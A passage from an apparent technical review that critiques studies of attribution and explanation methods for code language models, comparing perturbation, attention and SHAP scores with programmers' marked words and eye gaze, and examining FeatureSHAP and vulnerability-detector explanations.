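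The two columns also measure different things. A Jensen–Shannon distance can be large even if the averages are almost equal. The paper illustrates the measure with bootstrapped values, which come from resampling the data many times. If the distances in the table compare bootstrapped averages, a tiny difference between the averages can produce a large distance. For example, averages of 10,000 values with a standard deviation of 1 vary by only about 0.01, so two sets of averages centred 0.05 apart would barely overlap. The raw difference may therefore have been negligible before any adjustment.

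The adjustment assumes that the graph is right and that the data include every important confounder. It also assumes that the treatment doesn't change the confounders, which is questionable here. Fixing a bug often means adding a comparison or a line of code, and the numbers of comparisons and lines are both suspected confounders. Adjusting for them could remove part of the effect being measured. Comparing each buggy method with its own fixed version would avoid much of this problem.

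The refutation tests exposed one weak estimate. In the comparison of code with and without comments, the estimated effect for GPT-2 fell from 0.0026 to 0.0015 when Palacio and colleagues added a random variable that should have made no difference, so they declined to interpret it.

In another experiment, they chose the treatment themselves, as in ordinary perturbation. They hid all tokens of one grammatical kind in Python functions and used CodeBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden code, to restore them. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. This lowered its performance more, which they took as a sign that CodeBERT doesn't fully capture the syntax tree. The opposite interpretation is at least as natural, because a model that has learned Python's grammar should restore a missing `if` more easily than an arbitrary token.

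### Words that programmers mark and places where they look

Other researchers compare a model's attributions with what programmers consider important. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies models that write Python functions from English descriptions. Two programmers marked the important words in 1,138 descriptions, and a third checked some of their choices. On average, they marked 7 of the about 30 words in each description.

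Kou and colleagues computed word scores in twelve ways and called all of them "model attention", though only six use attention weights. Another four use gradients, and the remaining two, SHAP and BERT masking, use perturbation. BERT masking replaces one word at a time with the word that BERT predicts is most likely in its place. The code model then generates a new function, and the BLEU score between the old and new functions gives the word's importance.

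The table shows how well the highest-scoring words matched the marked ones, as an F1 score averaged over five models. Of the gradient and attention methods, it includes one each:

| Method | Top 5 words | Top 10 words | Top 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Gradient times input | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| Attention in the last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

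BERT masking comes closest to the programmers' choices, but SHAP, which also perturbs the input, ranks eighth of the twelve methods for the top five words and lower for longer lists. The result therefore doesn't favour perturbation in general. By Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, BERT masking leads only for the top five words. On GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, it scored 30.0% for the top five, slightly below SHAP's 31.7%.

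Kou and colleagues describe even the best scores as showing a consistent misalignment. Five words picked at random would score about 20%, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete.

In a separate study, 22 students rated three methods on eight tasks. They rated SHAP higher than the gradient method for matching their own attention (5.13 versus 4.59 out of 7), even though the gradient method matched the marked words better. The students never saw BERT masking, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred it.

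In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker instead of asking programmers to mark words. The programmers read Java methods and wrote summaries while the tracker recorded how often and how long their eyes rested on each token. Li and colleagues then had six models summarise the same methods and used SHAP to score each token's effect on the summary.

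| | Kou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | write Python from an English description | summarise Java in English |
| Sample | 1,138 descriptions | 68 methods |
| People | two labellers and a checker | 27 programmers |
| Human measure | words marked as important | number and length of eye fixations |
| Models | GPT-4 and five small open models | GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, StarCoder, Code Llama, NeuralCodeSum |
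| Model measure | twelve methods, including SHAP | SHAP |

The rank correlation between a model's SHAP scores and programmers' gaze was statistically significant in at most 22% of the Java methods, compared with 85% for the correlation between two models. The significant correlations with gaze were both positive and negative, often near 0.5 or −0.5. For GPT-4 and fixation length, they averaged −0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The gap around zero exists partly because weak correlations rarely reach significance in a short method.

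The results don't conflict. SHAP agreed poorly with people in both studies, and Li and colleagues didn't test BERT masking, which did best in the other study. The studies also used different kinds of human measures. According to *EyeLayer* (2026), researchers usually interpret gaze through the "eye-mind assumption" that the length of a fixation reflects processing time. A programmer may look for a long time at an unfamiliar name that turns out not to matter, and only glance at an important `return`.

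The two studies that use SHAP also sum its values differently. Kou and colleagues add up a word's signed effects on all output tokens, so positive and negative effects can cancel, whereas Li and colleagues add up absolute values. Testing BERT masking and SHAP on the same programs, and comparing both with gaze and marked words from the same programmers, would show which of these differences matter.

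### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

A program that highlights every number, adjective and verb in a task description would probably match the words programmers marked quite well without running the code model, since most of those words describe properties and operations. Conversely, if a model writes a particular function because of a misleading comment, a faithful explanation has to highlight that comment, and programmers may well disagree with the explanation.

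Faithfulness has to be tested on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of specified changes within a given tolerance, and if those changes are valid. Hiding tokens counts as a valid change if the model was trained on inputs with hidden tokens. Neither condition involves what people find important.

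The data from both comparisons support treating a model's agreement with programmers as separate from its performance. CodeParrot solved only 3.6% of the programming tasks, but when Kou and colleagues measured last-layer attention, it had the highest overlap of any model with the words programmers had marked, at 60.8% for the top ten. GPT-4 solved 67% and had the lowest overlap under BERT masking. Li and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's agreement with programmers' gaze and the quality of its summaries, which one expert had rated for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability.

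A study by Kou and colleagues gives only limited support for blaming a model's mistakes on words it "overlooked". They examined 211 incorrect functions and concluded that attention could explain 57 of them. In one, the description asked for an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the code required at least one "b". The words "zero or more" had low scores. But in 25 of the 57 cases, the model had given the relevant word a high score and still written the wrong code. To tell whether overlooked words explain the other 32, one would also need to know how often important words have low scores when the code is correct. For GPT-4, attention explained only 3 of 39 mistakes.

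### Recent models and vulnerability detectors

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of perturbation on code models. Its method, FeatureSHAP, scores whole parts of the input instead of tokens. A language model divides English prompts into meaningful segments, and a parser divides each source-code method into its declaration and top-level statements. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 parts reduces the possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. The code model writes a new output for each altered input, and FeatureSHAP compares it with the original output. For programs, this comparison uses CodeBLEU, which extends BLEU with syntax and data flow.

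To check the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each input, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only cases where the output stayed identical, so a good method should give the inserted sentence a score near zero. On code generation, the sentence's average share of the total score was between 0.010 and 0.029 for four models, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 for random scores.

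This result is much less impressive because the cases were selected so that the model gives the same output with and without the inserted sentence. Plain occlusion, which deletes only that sentence, would therefore always give it a score of exactly zero. FeatureSHAP can go wrong only in combinations where other parts of the prompt are also missing, and there the sentence may really affect the output.

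A second comparison raises a similar doubt. Vitale and colleagues inserted a sentence from another task and asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores without perturbing anything. For the smallest model on code generation, GPT-5-mini gave the sentence 0.028 and FeatureSHAP gave it 0.009. For GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-mini's average was lower, 0.014 against 0.025, but the difference wasn't significant. Because an informed guess did about as well as perturbation, this test provides little evidence about whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour.

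The cases they discarded may be more informative. They excluded about 13% of the benchmark's 1,140 programming tasks for having too many parts. Of the rest, only 127 remained for GPT-4.1-nano and at most 395 for any other model. An irrelevant sentence thus changed the text of the generated code in most tasks, even though the models' settings were meant to make their output repeatable. Some of these changes may be as trivial as a different variable name, but they show why a deletion test needs an irrelevant edit as a control.

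Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network and report that participants found them meaningful and useful for decisions. To measure faithfulness, they asked whether the most highlighted parts mattered most to the output. Participants could judge only whether the highlighting seemed reasonable, so their answers measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

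For vulnerability detectors, *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) provides an unusually clear comparison between removing an input and retraining without it. Its detector, VulnLens, reads source code together with written explanations of it:

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Trained and run with explanations | 77.2% |
| Trained with explanations, run without them | 67.1% |
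| Trained and run on code alone | 69.9% |

Removing the explanations from the trained detector's input lowers its score by 10.1 points, but a detector trained without them scores only 7.3 points lower than the full one. The 2.8-point difference suggests that part of the drop comes from the unfamiliar gap in the input, in addition to the lost information. The paper therefore treats the removal as a test of how much the detector relies on the explanations, rather than a measure of how much they help.

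Explanations matter for detectors because a warning can be correct for the wrong reason, as the reduced programs of Suneja and colleagues suggested. *UntrustVul* (2025) calls a warning untrustworthy if the lines highlighted as suspicious are unrelated to the vulnerability. In its example, the flaw is a line that opens a file without checking for redirection, but the highlighted code is unrelated. Programmers have reason to distrust such a warning, though irrelevant highlighting has two possible causes. The detector may rely on irrelevant code, or the highlighting may misrepresent a detector that relies on the right line. Changing the highlighted lines and then the vulnerable one, and running the detector after each change, would help distinguish these causes.

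None of these studies scores how much each part of an input affects the output of a frontier system of 2026. Vitale and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the small GPT-4.1-nano. The VulnLens paper includes GPT-5.5 only as a detector for comparison. Spiess and colleagues edited programs given to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but measured how often the answers were correct, not which parts of the code those answers depended on.
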